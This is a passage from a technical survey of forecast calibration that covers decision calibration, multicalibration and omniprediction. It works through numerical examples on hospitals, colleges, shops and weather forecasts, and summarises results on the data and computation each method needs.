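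Tang and colleagues also found a gap in the smoothed version of Zhao and colleagues' method. It requires inverting a matrix estimated from data, and the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the matrix gets closer to having no inverse. Tang and colleagues stabilise the calculation by adding a small term to the matrix. The number of cases they need grows like 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁶ for a repaired version of the earlier method. The computing time still depends on being able to solve the search problem, which they turn into a standard problem of fitting a model to data.

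### Tests on images

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues tried their method on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images. A neural network that was about 90% accurate predicted which of seven conditions each image showed. They used about 15% of the images to correct the network's forecasts and another 10% to test them. In one test, a hospital had to decide whether to treat a patient. Leaving a malignant condition untreated carried a high loss, and treating a harmless one carried a moderate loss. The hospital's loss was generally much greater than the forecasts predicted before the correction, but almost matched the prediction afterwards.

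They also drew 500 loss functions at random, each with three actions. Both the average and the largest gap between predicted and actual loss fell, and most of the improvement came within about five rounds. The gaps became smaller than with Dirichlet calibration, an existing method that adjusts all the class probabilities together. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points. The losses improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that users could predict their losses more accurately. Results for randomly drawn loss functions may also be a poor guide to results for a forecaster's real users.

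A second test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects. Existing networks were corrected with 40,000 images and tested on another 10,000, using between 10 and 1,000 classes. The gap between predicted and actual loss shrank even with 1,000 classes, but by less, because the method needed more rounds and was more likely to overfit the correction data. Dirichlet calibration got worse much faster than this method did as the number of classes grew.

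### Calibrated models that disagree

A hospital may have two models that are about equally accurate but lead to different treatment decisions for the same patient. Making their forecasts more similar doesn't necessarily make the decisions agree. Suppose the hospital treats everyone whose predicted chance of being ill is above 50%. If one model predicts 49% for a patient and the other predicts 51%, the hospital would treat the patient only if it used the second model.

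Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, showed that making forecasts agree can even lead to worse decisions. They examined a method called Reconcile, which Roth and others published in 2023. It finds the cases in which two models disagree and corrects the model whose average forecast is further from the truth. Here is an example of theirs with numbers filled in, where half of the patients belong to each group:

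| | Group 1 (all healthy) | Group 2 (all ill) | Squared error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | 100% |
| Model A after Reconcile | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | 100% |

Half of all patients are ill, but model A's average forecast is only 30%, so Reconcile raises each of its forecasts by 20 percentage points. This lowers model A's squared error and brings its forecasts into line with model B's. But the hospital now treats all the healthy patients and still treats none of the ill ones.

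Calibrating each model separately for the hospital's decision isn't enough either. In a case like one that Du and colleagues describe, there are four groups of patients:

| Group | Share of patients | Actually ill | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 26% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 90% | 26% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both models are calibrated. For instance, model A forecasts 26% for groups 1 and 2, and (40 × 10% + 10 × 90%)/50 = 26% of these patients are ill. The models are also equally accurate, but they recommend different decisions for 20% of patients. The hospital would find no error if it tested each model separately. It can see the errors only by looking at the patients on whom the models disagree, 90% of whom are ill.

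Du and colleagues' method, ReDCal, looks for a large group in which the models recommend different actions and at least one model predicts a clear difference in loss between them. It compares this difference with the actual one and corrects the forecasts of the model that is further off. Finally, it applies decision calibration within the group so that the correction doesn't lead to a worse action, as Reconcile's did. In the example, this would raise model A's forecast for group 2 and model B's forecast for group 3 to 90%, and both models would then recommend treating groups 2, 3 and 4.

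ReDCal requires a finite list of loss functions, so it avoids the difficult search over all possible users. Du and colleagues proved that it lowers both models' squared error and leaves only a small share of cases in which the models clearly disagree on the best action. A user's losses can rise, but the forecaster can make the limit on this increase as small as they like by calibrating more precisely within each group.

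The experiments compared ReDCal with Reconcile on ImageNet and HAM10000, using two networks in each test and loss functions that were wholly or partly random. ReDCal reduced losses on the test images more than Reconcile did, although it improved the squared error less. Reconcile sometimes increased the losses. Running ReDCal on models that already had decision calibration reduced the losses further.

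## Calibration within subgroups

Both hospital models in the last example were calibrated, and their errors became visible only within one group of patients. A forecaster can look for such errors in advance by choosing a collection of groups and requiring calibration within each. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced this requirement and named it multicalibration.

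Suppose a college forecasts each applicant's chance of passing a course. The course costs a student 0.4 and is worth 1 to those who pass. Applicants come from two equally large groups with pass rates of 80% and 20%, but the forecast is 50% for everyone. This forecast is calibrated, because half of all applicants pass. The average gains per applicant are:

| Who takes the course | Group 1 (80% pass) | Group 2 (20% pass) | All applicants |
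|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Group 1 only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

A college that sees only the forecast has to give everyone the same advice, and its best option is to recommend the course. The college also correctly predicts the average gain of 0.1. But members of group 2 lose 0.2 each by following the advice, and the average gain would double if only group 1 took the course.

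If the course cost 0.6, the college would advise everyone against it, and members of group 1 would each miss out on a gain of 0.2. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were mainly concerned with this kind of harm. In their example, a lender puts little effort into forecasting for a poorer community and assigns all its members the same low probability of repaying a loan. The forecast can be calibrated within the community and still lead the lender to reject members who would have repaid.

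### What multicalibration requires

A predictor f is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if

Calibration within subgroups requires that E[Y | f(X) = v, X in G] = v for every group G in the collection and every value v that f assigns to members of G.

The collection usually includes the whole population, and its groups may overlap. The college's forecast is miscalibrated in both groups, because 80% of applicants with a forecast of 50% pass in one group and 20% pass in the other. In practice, forecasters allow a small tolerance α. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require the gap between forecast and frequency to be at most α for all but a share α of each group's members.

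The collection can't contain every possible group, because one such group is "the applicants who will pass", and only a forecaster with perfect foresight could be calibrated on it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider groups that a simple computation can identify from the features, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes.

They illustrate the restriction with two cities. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in the first city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in the second. It rains on eight of those days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor might complain that its dry days were given a much higher chance of rain than the second city's dry days. But nobody could have picked out the dry days beforehand, so the complaint isn't evidence of a bad forecast.

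One condition of the guarantee for full-distribution calibration is that the decision-maker knows nothing relevant beyond the forecast. Multicalibration relaxes this condition. For a yes-or-no outcome, someone who also knows that a case belongs to a group G on which the forecast is calibrated can still rely on the best response to the forecast and on the loss predicted for that response. If the forecast is also calibrated over the whole population, the same holds for someone who knows that a case is outside G.

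The guarantee may not hold when someone knows two of an applicant's group memberships. Suppose younger applicants pass 80% of the time in the day class and 20% of the time in the evening class, and the rates are reversed for older applicants. If all four combinations are equally common, a forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated for each age group and each class. But the college still gains only 0.1 per applicant by recommending the course to everyone, when it could gain 0.2 by using age and class together. To detect this error, the forecaster has to add the combinations of age and class to the collection of subgroups.

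### Weaker versions

Multiaccuracy requires only that the average forecast in each group equal the average outcome, without separating the members by forecast. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example in which everyone in a group has a 50% chance, but a forecaster gives half of the members 100% and the other half 0%. The forecasts are still right on average. With a course fee of 0.4, the college would recommend the course to the first half and predict a gain of 0.6 each, but they would gain only 0.1 on average. The other half would also have gained 0.1 on average, but the college would not recommend the course to them.

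Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, fill in the steps between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. They require

E[w(f(X)) (Y − f(X)) | X in G] = 0

for every group G and every weight function w from a chosen set. (They average over the whole population, which makes no difference when the error is exactly zero.) With only the constant weight w = 1, this is multiaccuracy. With a separate weight function that picks out each forecast value, it is full multicalibration. Degree-k multicalibration uses the powers of the forecast from 0 to k − 1 as weights, so degree 2 adds the forecast itself to the constant.

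That one extra condition rules out overconfidence. Let p(X) be the true probability. Within a group, the condition says that E[f p] = E[f²]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that E[f p]² is at most E[f²] E[p²], and combining the two gives

E[f²] ≤ E[p²].

Since the means are equal too, the forecasts in the group can't vary more than the true probabilities do. The forecaster who says 0% or 100% when the true probability is always 50% fails, because E[f²] is 0.5 and E[p²] is 0.25.

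Degree 2 doesn't protect every decision, though. Suppose these three forecasts are equally common in a group:

| Forecast | Actual pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| 80% | 90% | +10 points |

The errors add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by the forecasts (2 − 10 + 8). The predictor therefore passes at degree 2 and fails only at degree 3, which also uses the squared forecasts. With a fee of 0.4, applicants with a forecast of 50% would take the course expecting to gain 0.1 each, but would lose 0.1.

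The weaker versions need much less data when there are many classes. Gopalan and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed for low-degree multicalibration grows only polynomially with the number of classes, whereas their bound for the full version grows exponentially. They also showed that degree 2 is enough for a predictor's squared error to be about as low as that of the best function in the family that defines the groups.

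### Correcting a predictor step by step

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated predictor for yes-or-no outcomes:

1. Start with a forecast of 50% for everyone, or with an existing model.
2. Look for a group and a forecast value for which the average outcome differs from the forecast by more than the tolerance. Skip combinations with very few cases.
3. Shift the forecast for those cases by the difference.
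4. Repeat until no such combination remains.

Suppose a hospital wants forecasts of complications that are calibrated for smokers, for patients over 60 and for everyone. The four combinations of smoking and age are equally common. The risk is 20% for younger non-smokers, 40% for younger smokers, 60% for older non-smokers and 80% for older smokers. The last column shows the average squared distance between the forecasts and these risks:

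| Correction | Younger non-smokers | Younger smokers | Older non-smokers | Older smokers | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Over 60 with 50%: raise to 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 0.03 |
| Everyone with 50%: lower to 30% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 0.01 |
| Smokers with 70%: raise to 80% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 0.0075 |
| Smokers with 30%: raise to 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 80% | 0.005 |
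| Over 60 with 70%: lower to 60% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.0025 |
| Everyone with 30%: lower to 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0 |

Correcting the forecast for one group can expose an error in another. After the second correction, the forecast of 70% is right on average for the over-60s. Raising it for the smokers among them leaves only the non-smokers over 60 with a forecast of 70%, and their actual risk is 60%.

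As in the method for decision calibration, the corrections must end because each one lowers the average squared distance by at least a fixed amount. The reduction is the share of cases that the correction affects times the square of the shift. The first correction, for example, moves the forecasts for half of the patients by 0.2, which lowers the average squared distance by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α³λγ), where α is the tolerance, λ is the width of the intervals into which the algorithm sorts forecasts, and γ is the share of cases in the smallest group.

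The same argument shows that correcting an existing model needn't make it less accurate. The argument assumes that the forecaster knows the average outcomes, but in practice these have to be estimated from data. Each correction changes which cases share a forecast, and so which averages the forecaster checks next. Because these checks reuse the same data, some of the estimates will reflect chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this problem by checking each forecast with a procedure that reveals the average outcome only if the forecast is clearly wrong. The procedure also adds noise, so that no result depends much on any single case.

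Finding a biased group is easy when the collection contains only a few groups. For a very large collection, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance whenever membership in some group in the collection does. Finding the worst-served user in decision calibration poses the same kind of problem.

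### The same algorithm for other functionals

Noarov and Roth extend the algorithm beyond yes-or-no outcomes by replacing the difference between outcome and forecast with the expected value of an identification function V. At each step, their algorithm finds the group and reported value for which V² times the share of cases is largest. It then changes the report for those cases to the grid value that brings V closest to zero. Since V is the slope of a loss function that the true value minimises, each change lowers the average loss. For the mean, this loss is half the squared error, which gives the original argument.

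In the earlier example, a shop has quiet and busy days, and the forecaster always reports 140 as the 0.9-quantile of demand. This report is calibrated over all days, but it is too high for quiet days and too low for busy ones. The algorithm lowers it to 130 on quiet days, which cuts the shop's average cost from 50 to 47.5 a day. It then raises the report to 150 on busy days, which cuts the average cost to 45.

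The proof covers elicitable functionals for which the expected value of V rises strictly with the report, by at most L per unit. For a quantile, this means outcomes can't concentrate at a single point. If the functional lies between 0 and 1 and the grid has m values, the final error is at most 4L²/m. This error is the sum, over the reported values in a group, of V² times the share of all cases that are in the group and have that report. The number of corrections is at most m²/L times the amount by which the starting loss exceeds the loss of the true values. Doubling m therefore halves the error bound but may take four times as many corrections.

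### Why groups and functionals can't replace each other

The groups determine which cases the forecaster compares with the forecast, and the functional determines what has to match in those cases. We can see the difference by giving the same shop four calibrated forecasts. It loses 9 on each missed sale and 1 on each unsold unit, and it orders whatever number the forecaster reports:

| Reported functional | Calibrated over all days | Calibrated on quiet days and on busy days |
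|---|---|---|
| Mean | order 100, cost 130 | order 90 or 110, cost 125 |
| 0.9-quantile | order 140, cost 50 | order 130 or 150, cost 45 |

Calibrating the mean within groups saves only 5 a day, and adding more groups would save nothing further because the reports of 90 and 110 are already the true means. The shop still loses money because it needs a different functional.

A better functional does not make up for missing groups either. Every day, a forecaster could report the whole distribution of demand pooled over quiet and busy days. That forecast has full-distribution calibration, but its 0.9-quantile is 140, so the shop still pays 50.

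The right functional depends on the decision. Suppose the shop can rent a packing machine for 200 a day that saves 2 per unit of demand. Renting is worthwhile when mean demand exceeds 100, so the shop should rent only on busy days, when it would save 20 a day on average after paying the rent. The shop can work this out from the forecaster who reports means of 90 and 110, but not from the one who reports 0.9-quantiles of 130 and 150. Those quantiles are correct in both groups, but a day with a 0.9-quantile of 150 can have a mean below 100.

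The choice of functional matters less for yes-or-no outcomes, because the probability of a yes determines the whole distribution. This may be why discussions of multicalibration often don't specify the functional.

### How much data it takes

Theorists often measure multicalibration error by adding up the weighted gaps between forecast and frequency within each group, as for ordinary calibration, and taking the largest total. The weights are shares of the whole population, so errors in small groups count for little. If a group contains 1% of the population and its forecasts are all 30 percentage points too high, its error is only 0.003.

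According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026), learning a predictor with an error of ε by this measure takes about 1/ε³ cases when the collection of groups is finite and not too large. No method can do substantially better, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The same paper gives a figure of about 1/ε⁷ cases for the original algorithm, which therefore needs about 128 times as much data to halve the error.

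The first methods to reach 1/ε³ gave randomised forecasts, so two identical patients could receive different risks. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) explains why a forecaster can't simply draw the random numbers once and keep them. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, and the outcome is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. The first kind gets a forecast of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a forecast of 2/3 otherwise. For the second kind, these probabilities are swapped. Both forecasts are calibrated, because the outcome is 1 in a third of the cases that receive 1/3 and in two thirds of those that receive 2/3. But if all cases of the same kind must get the same forecast, either 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

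Randomness causes trouble only for common kinds of case, and the data contain many examples of these. For each kind, their method calculates a range that should contain the true average. This range is narrow if the kind appears often in the data. The method restricts the random forecasts to values near that range, then fixes the random draws. The resulting predictor always gives the same forecast for the same features and still needs only about 1/ε³ cases.

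For large collections, the forecaster can't check the groups one by one and must use a learning algorithm that returns the group that best fits a given set of weights. Okoroafor showed that about d/ε³ cases are enough for this, where d measures the complexity of the collection (its VC dimension). A forecaster that could check every group, or a list of groups that represents the collection closely enough, would need only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases. If d is 1/ε², for example, the forecaster needs about 1/ε⁵ cases with the learning algorithm and 1/ε⁴ without it. Okoroafor also proved that, over a wide range of d, methods that use the learning algorithm a reasonable number of times can't avoid needing the extra cases.

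Measuring the error of someone else's predictor can be even harder. The auditor must find the single group with the largest total error, but this group's forecasts may be too high at some values and too low at others. With m forecast values, there are 2^m such patterns. Okoroafor proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, there are collections of groups for which learning a multicalibrated predictor is feasible but no efficient method can even approximate a given predictor's error. A stricter requirement, swap multicalibration, is easier to audit because the auditor can choose a different group for each forecast value and search for each one separately.

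### Forecasting one round at a time

Calibration is similarly difficult when forecasts are made one at a time and an opponent may choose the outcomes. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) starts with a forecaster who knows the true probability in each of T rounds and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/m. The rounding errors add up to at most about T/m. If each of the m forecast values is used in T/m rounds, chance makes its outcomes miss their expected total by about √(T/m), which adds up to √(mT) over all m values. The two sources of error both equal T^(2/3) when m is T^(1/3). Over a million rounds, this means 100 different forecast values and a total error of about 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

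For ordinary calibration over T rounds, a forecaster can make the error grow slightly more slowly than T^(2/3) by sometimes misreporting the probability so that errors cancel. Three groups are enough to prevent this. The first contains the rounds in which the forecast is well above the true probability, the second those in which it is well below, and the third the rest. Misreporting creates a bias in the first two groups, and honest forecasts leave the random errors in the third uncancelled. No method can therefore guarantee slower growth than T^(2/3) across all three groups, so multicalibration is strictly harder than calibration in this setting.

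These groups depend on the forecast as well as the features. When groups depend only on the features and their number is fixed, the forecaster can run a separate calibration method for each combination of memberships, and the error grows no faster than for ordinary calibration. But if the number of such groups grows like (log T)^3, the T^(2/3) lower bound on the error applies again, up to logarithmic factors.

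The method in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* achieves an error of about T^(2/3) for any elicitable functional whose identification function doesn't change too quickly with the report.

### Whether correction helps trained models

A well-trained model may not need correcting. Training that minimises the loss over a flexible enough class of models should already have made any shift in a group's forecasts that would lower the loss. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea for neural networks, but the theory assumes idealised training, so it doesn't establish how real models behave.

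Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran the first large test. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, mostly by attributes such as race, sex and age, and measured the calibration error in the worst group. On five tabular datasets, they ran correction algorithms over 40,000 times on more than 1,000 trained models. They compared the original algorithm with a newer family of algorithms from 2023 and with isotonic regression, an older method that replaces each forecast with a non-decreasing function of it and ignores the groups. The worst-group errors on MEPS, a survey of medical spending in the United States, were:

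| Model | Uncorrected | Original algorithm | Newer algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

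The first three models were already fairly well calibrated, and correction brought them no statistically significant improvement. The other three improved a lot. But the original algorithm produced the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, for all six models. This is probably because the best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none for the model, so the algorithm was building a predictor from scratch. As a result, the neural network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%.

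Results on the other tabular datasets were similar, except on a set of mortgage applications, where correction reduced the worst-group error of the better models by 0.03 to 0.07. Correction needs data that the model hasn't already fitted, and setting this data aside can lower accuracy. For a neural network on the mortgage data, setting aside 40% of the training data gave the lowest worst-group error, but accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower than with 10% set aside, which gave the highest accuracy.

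Correction worked better on images and text, where there was more data. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. The largest improvement was from 0.07 to 0.02, for a network that classifies images of tissue. Isotonic regression was competitive here too. It lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.032 for a language model that detects toxic comments, compared with 0.043 for the original algorithm. The original algorithm did better for a network that classifies product reviews, with 0.047 against 0.078. Hansen and colleagues used short lists of groups they had chosen themselves, so these results provide little evidence about the very large collections that the theory covers.

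Later results are also mixed. In a comparison in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic regression lowered a measure of multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, and a method based on boosted decision trees lowered it to 0.042. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the forecasts, raised it to 0.406.

The strongest evidence for practical use comes from Meta, which uses the algorithm described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) in hundreds of production models. The algorithm doesn't need a list of protected groups, and Tax, Haimovich and colleagues report that it often improves other measures of performance. Hansen and colleagues found correction most useful when there is a lot of data, and Meta has far more than most forecasters.

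*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to rounding. Multicalibration compares cases that share a forecast, so the algorithms have to round the forecasts to a limited set of values at every step. A model that gives thousands of patients slightly different risks can lose some of that detail at each rounding.

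## One forecast for many decision-makers

A public weather forecast has users whom the forecaster will never meet. The forecaster may not know their loss functions, or even how many actions they can choose from. Decision calibration requires stating this in advance, but a forecaster can also make a promise to every user whose losses stay within fixed limits. The strength of the promise then depends on the benchmark, the alternative that a user who trusts the forecast is sure to match:

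| Benchmark | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| The best single action, taken in every case | U-calibration |
| The best rule that sees only the forecast | Calibration |
| The best model in a reference class that sees the features | Omniprediction |

### The best single action

In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider people who follow a daily forecast of a yes-or-no event, such as rain. They compare each person's losses with those from the single action that would have been best in hindsight, which is also the best response to the overall frequency of rain. The U-calibration error is the largest extra loss that any user with bounded losses incurs by following the forecasts instead of always taking that action.

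A good Brier score doesn't guarantee that this error is small. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says either 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. The Brier score is 0.2, which beats the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. But the person with the umbrella from the first example loses 0.1 by carrying it needlessly and 0.9 by getting wet. By carrying it every day, this person loses 0.05 a day on average. By following the forecasts, they lose 0.1, because they get wet on 10% of days and carry the umbrella needlessly on another 10%. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, for every bounded scoring rule, forecasts can score as well as the overall frequency does and still harm some other user.

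Calibration protects all these users. If losses lie between −1 and 1, nobody's average shortfall exceeds four times the average gap between forecast and frequency. But users can be protected without calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a chance of rain just below 50% before every dry day and just above 50% before every wet one, and never uses the same number twice. Because each number appears only once, the frequency of rain for it is either 0% or 100%, so each forecast misses by about 50 percentage points. Yet nobody does worse with these forecasts than by assuming 50% every day, since each forecast is slightly closer than 50% to what happens.

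Checking users with two actions is enough to check every user. Each action's expected loss, plotted against the probability of rain, is a straight line. The user always picks the action with the lowest expected loss, so the graph of the loss from the best response consists of straight pieces that meet where the user switches actions. Any such graph is a sum of graphs with a single bend, plus a straight line that doesn't affect the comparison. Each single-bend graph belongs to a user with two actions, like the farmer who covers a crop when the forecast exceeds C/L. Any user's shortfall is therefore the sum of the shortfalls of these two-action users, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the largest shortfall among suitably scaled two-action users is at least half of the U-calibration error.

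This shortcut fails for more than two outcomes. Forecasts can then be calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error.

U-calibration is also easier to achieve than calibration when an opponent chooses the outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues gave a method whose total error over T rounds grows like √T, the best possible rate even for a forecaster who knows the user's losses. No method can achieve this rate for ordinary calibration error. With K possible outcomes, their bound is K√T, but it then applies to each user's expected shortfall, not to the expected shortfall of whichever user turns out to be worst off.

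U-calibration's weakness is its low benchmark. In the example with forecasts close to 50%, the person with the umbrella carries it every day. Someone who noticed that forecasts below 50% always precede dry days would never carry it needlessly.

### The best rule that sees only the forecast

Calibration rules out such missed opportunities because no re-mapping of calibrated forecasts can improve on the best response to them. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, proved the converse for forecasts made one round at a time. In that setting, a forecasting method is calibrated in the long run if and only if every user with bounded losses has no regret in the long run, where regret is the largest reduction in loss that a re-mapping could have achieved.

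The proof uses the link between regret and the miscalibration term in Murphy's split, which holds for any user's losses. If the average squared gap between forecast and frequency is κ, a user's regret is at most M√κ, where M limits how much the user's losses can change with the forecast. Methods designed to make the squared gap small therefore limit regret for all users at once.

Some benchmarks fall between the best single action and the best re-mapping because they allow only some re-mappings. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies how to correct a forecast so that, for every loss function, it does about as well as the best re-mapping from a restricted class. One such class is the re-mappings that never reverse the order of two forecasts. Suppose forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% are equally common, and it rains after 10%, 50%, 30% and 90% of them. The pool adjacent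 violators algorithm, the standard method for isotonic regression, merges neighbours whose frequencies are in the wrong order. Here it merges the middle two, giving corrected forecasts of 10%, 40%, 40% and 90%. The algorithm is designed only to minimise squared error, but *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* shows that its result also does about as well as the best order-preserving re-mapping for all the other losses.

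### Making a rival forecaster redundant

Two calibrated forecasters can both leave users without regret and still differ in value, and which of them is better may depend on the user. Here is an example from Foster and Hart with ten days:

| Number of days | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | rain |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | dry |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | dry |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | rain |
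| 1 | 80% | 100% | rain |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | dry |

Both forecasters are calibrated, and C has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16. But someone who bets each day on rain or dry weather wins 8 of the 10 bets by following B and 7 by following C, who gives no guidance on six of the days.

Foster and Hart had earlier introduced "calibeating", which means beating a rival's Brier score by at least the rival's miscalibration. C calibeats B because B has no miscalibration and C's Brier score is lower. The example shows that calibeating under one scoring rule doesn't imply calibeating under the others, even for a calibrated forecaster.

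They therefore propose complete calibeating, which requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every group of days that share the same pair of forecasts. C fails because it never rains on the three days when B forecasts 20% and C forecasts 50%. Someone who saw both forecasts could predict the weather correctly on all ten days. Foster and Hart proved that complete calibeating is equivalent to guaranteeing that every user with bounded losses has no regret and would not benefit from also seeing the rival's forecast. A forecaster can achieve this by running a separate calibration method for each value of the rival's forecast.

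A simpler method is to forecast the frequency of rain on past days when the rival gave the same forecast as today. This calibeats the rival for every loss that changes smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail for users who switch actions abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the rival gives the same forecast every day and it rains every second day, starting with a dry one. The running frequency is 50% before each dry day after the first and just below 50% before each wet day. Someone who bets on rain whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses every bet, though always betting on rain would win half the time.

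### The best model that sees the features

Instead of one rival, a forecaster may want to match a whole class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain size. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced this goal. Let a(v) be a user's best response to the forecast v, and let c(X) be the action that model c recommends for a case with features X. For yes-or-no outcomes, f is an omnipredictor if

E[ℓ(a(f(X)), Y)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(X), Y)] + ε

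for every loss function ℓ in a stated set and every model c in the reference class, where ε is a small tolerance. The best model may be different for each loss function. The forecaster trains one predictor, and each user then applies their own best-response rule without any further training. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, note that this is useful when losses depend on something unknown at the time of training, such as a market price.

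Calibration alone isn't enough. In the earlier example, a college that forecasts a 50% chance of passing for everyone gains 0.1 per applicant, while a model that recommends the course only to group 1 gains 0.2. Multicalibration closes this gap. The proof compares the real outcome Y with a simulated outcome Ỹ, which is 1 with probability f(X) and 0 otherwise:

E[ℓ(a(f(X)), Y)] = E[ℓ(a(f(X)), Ỹ)] (by calibration)

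≤ E[ℓ(c(X), Ỹ)] (by best response)

= E[ℓ(c(X), Y)] (by accuracy within groups)

The first line replaces real outcomes with simulated ones. Write Δ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0) for the extra loss from action a when the event happens. The replacement changes the expected loss by the size of

E[Δ(a(f(X))) (Y − f(X))].

Every case with the same forecast gets the same action, and calibration makes Y − f(X) average to zero over those cases, so the whole expression is zero. This step needs only calibration over the whole population.

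The second line holds without calibration. The simulated outcomes follow the forecast by construction, so no rule, even one that uses every feature, can beat the best response to the forecast.

The third line brings back the real outcomes while the model chooses the actions. This changes the model's expected loss by the size of

E[Δ(c(X)) (Y − f(X))].

The model may recommend different actions for cases with the same forecast, so overall calibration doesn't guarantee that this is zero. It is zero if the average forecast is right within each group of cases for which the model recommends the same action. A forecaster can guarantee this for every model in the class by including all these groups in the collection. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) states the two replacements as separate lemmas and also applies them to outcomes with several classes.

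### Calibration plus multiaccuracy

The proof needs calibration over the whole population but not within groups. Within groups, it needs only multiaccuracy, which requires average forecasts to be right. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) calls this combination calibrated multiaccuracy and shows that it takes about as much computation as multiaccuracy alone.

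The losses determine which averages have to be right. If the action is a number r and the loss is squared error, then Δ(r) = 1 − 2r, and the last step of the proof requires only that the forecast errors average zero and be uncorrelated with c(X). The same two tests are enough for the logistic loss and the other convex losses used to fit generalised linear models. Other losses give different functions Δ, and each may need its own tests.

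The original theorem covers all convex losses without these extra tests, because it assumes multicalibration. In this version, the models replace the groups, and the requirement is

E[c(X) (Y − f(X)) | f(X) = v] = 0 for every forecast v,

together with calibration. Among the cases with forecast v, the model's average recommendation must then be the same whether or not the event happens. Call this average m. When the loss is convex, recommending m in all these cases is at least as good as the model's varying recommendations. But m is then a single action for all cases with forecast v, so it can't beat the best response to v. If multicalibration holds only approximately, the loss must also not change too steeply with the action, which is why *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) states the theorem for convex losses with a limited slope.

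A multiaccurate forecast can be worthless if it isn't calibrated. Here is a small version of an example from *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026). Someone tosses three fair coins, and the event is that the third lands heads. The forecaster says 100% if the first coin lands heads and 0% if it doesn't. The reference class contains the models that use only the total number of heads. The first and third coins contribute to that number in the same way, so the average forecast is right for every total. But the first coin is independent of the third, so no use of the forecast beats guessing. A model in the reference class that predicts heads when at least two coins land heads is right 75% of the time.

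Recalibrating this forecaster doesn't help. It would change each forecast to 50%, which is wrong on average when two of the coins land heads, because the third is then heads two-thirds of the time. Forecasting the share of coins that land heads satisfies both conditions, and the best response to it matches the 75% model.

Casacuberta and colleagues also showed that a method for finding multiaccurate predictors is much more useful when run repeatedly. Each run produces a predictor that is multiaccurate even among cases with the same average forecast from the earlier runs. Choosing at random among these predictors gives a forecast that is multiaccurate and calibrated, so it can compete with the best model.

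### What omniprediction leaves out

Most known methods for omniprediction use some form of calibration and multiaccuracy. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (October 2026), Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved that omniprediction requires neither; an omnipredictor's forecasts don't even have to be right on average.

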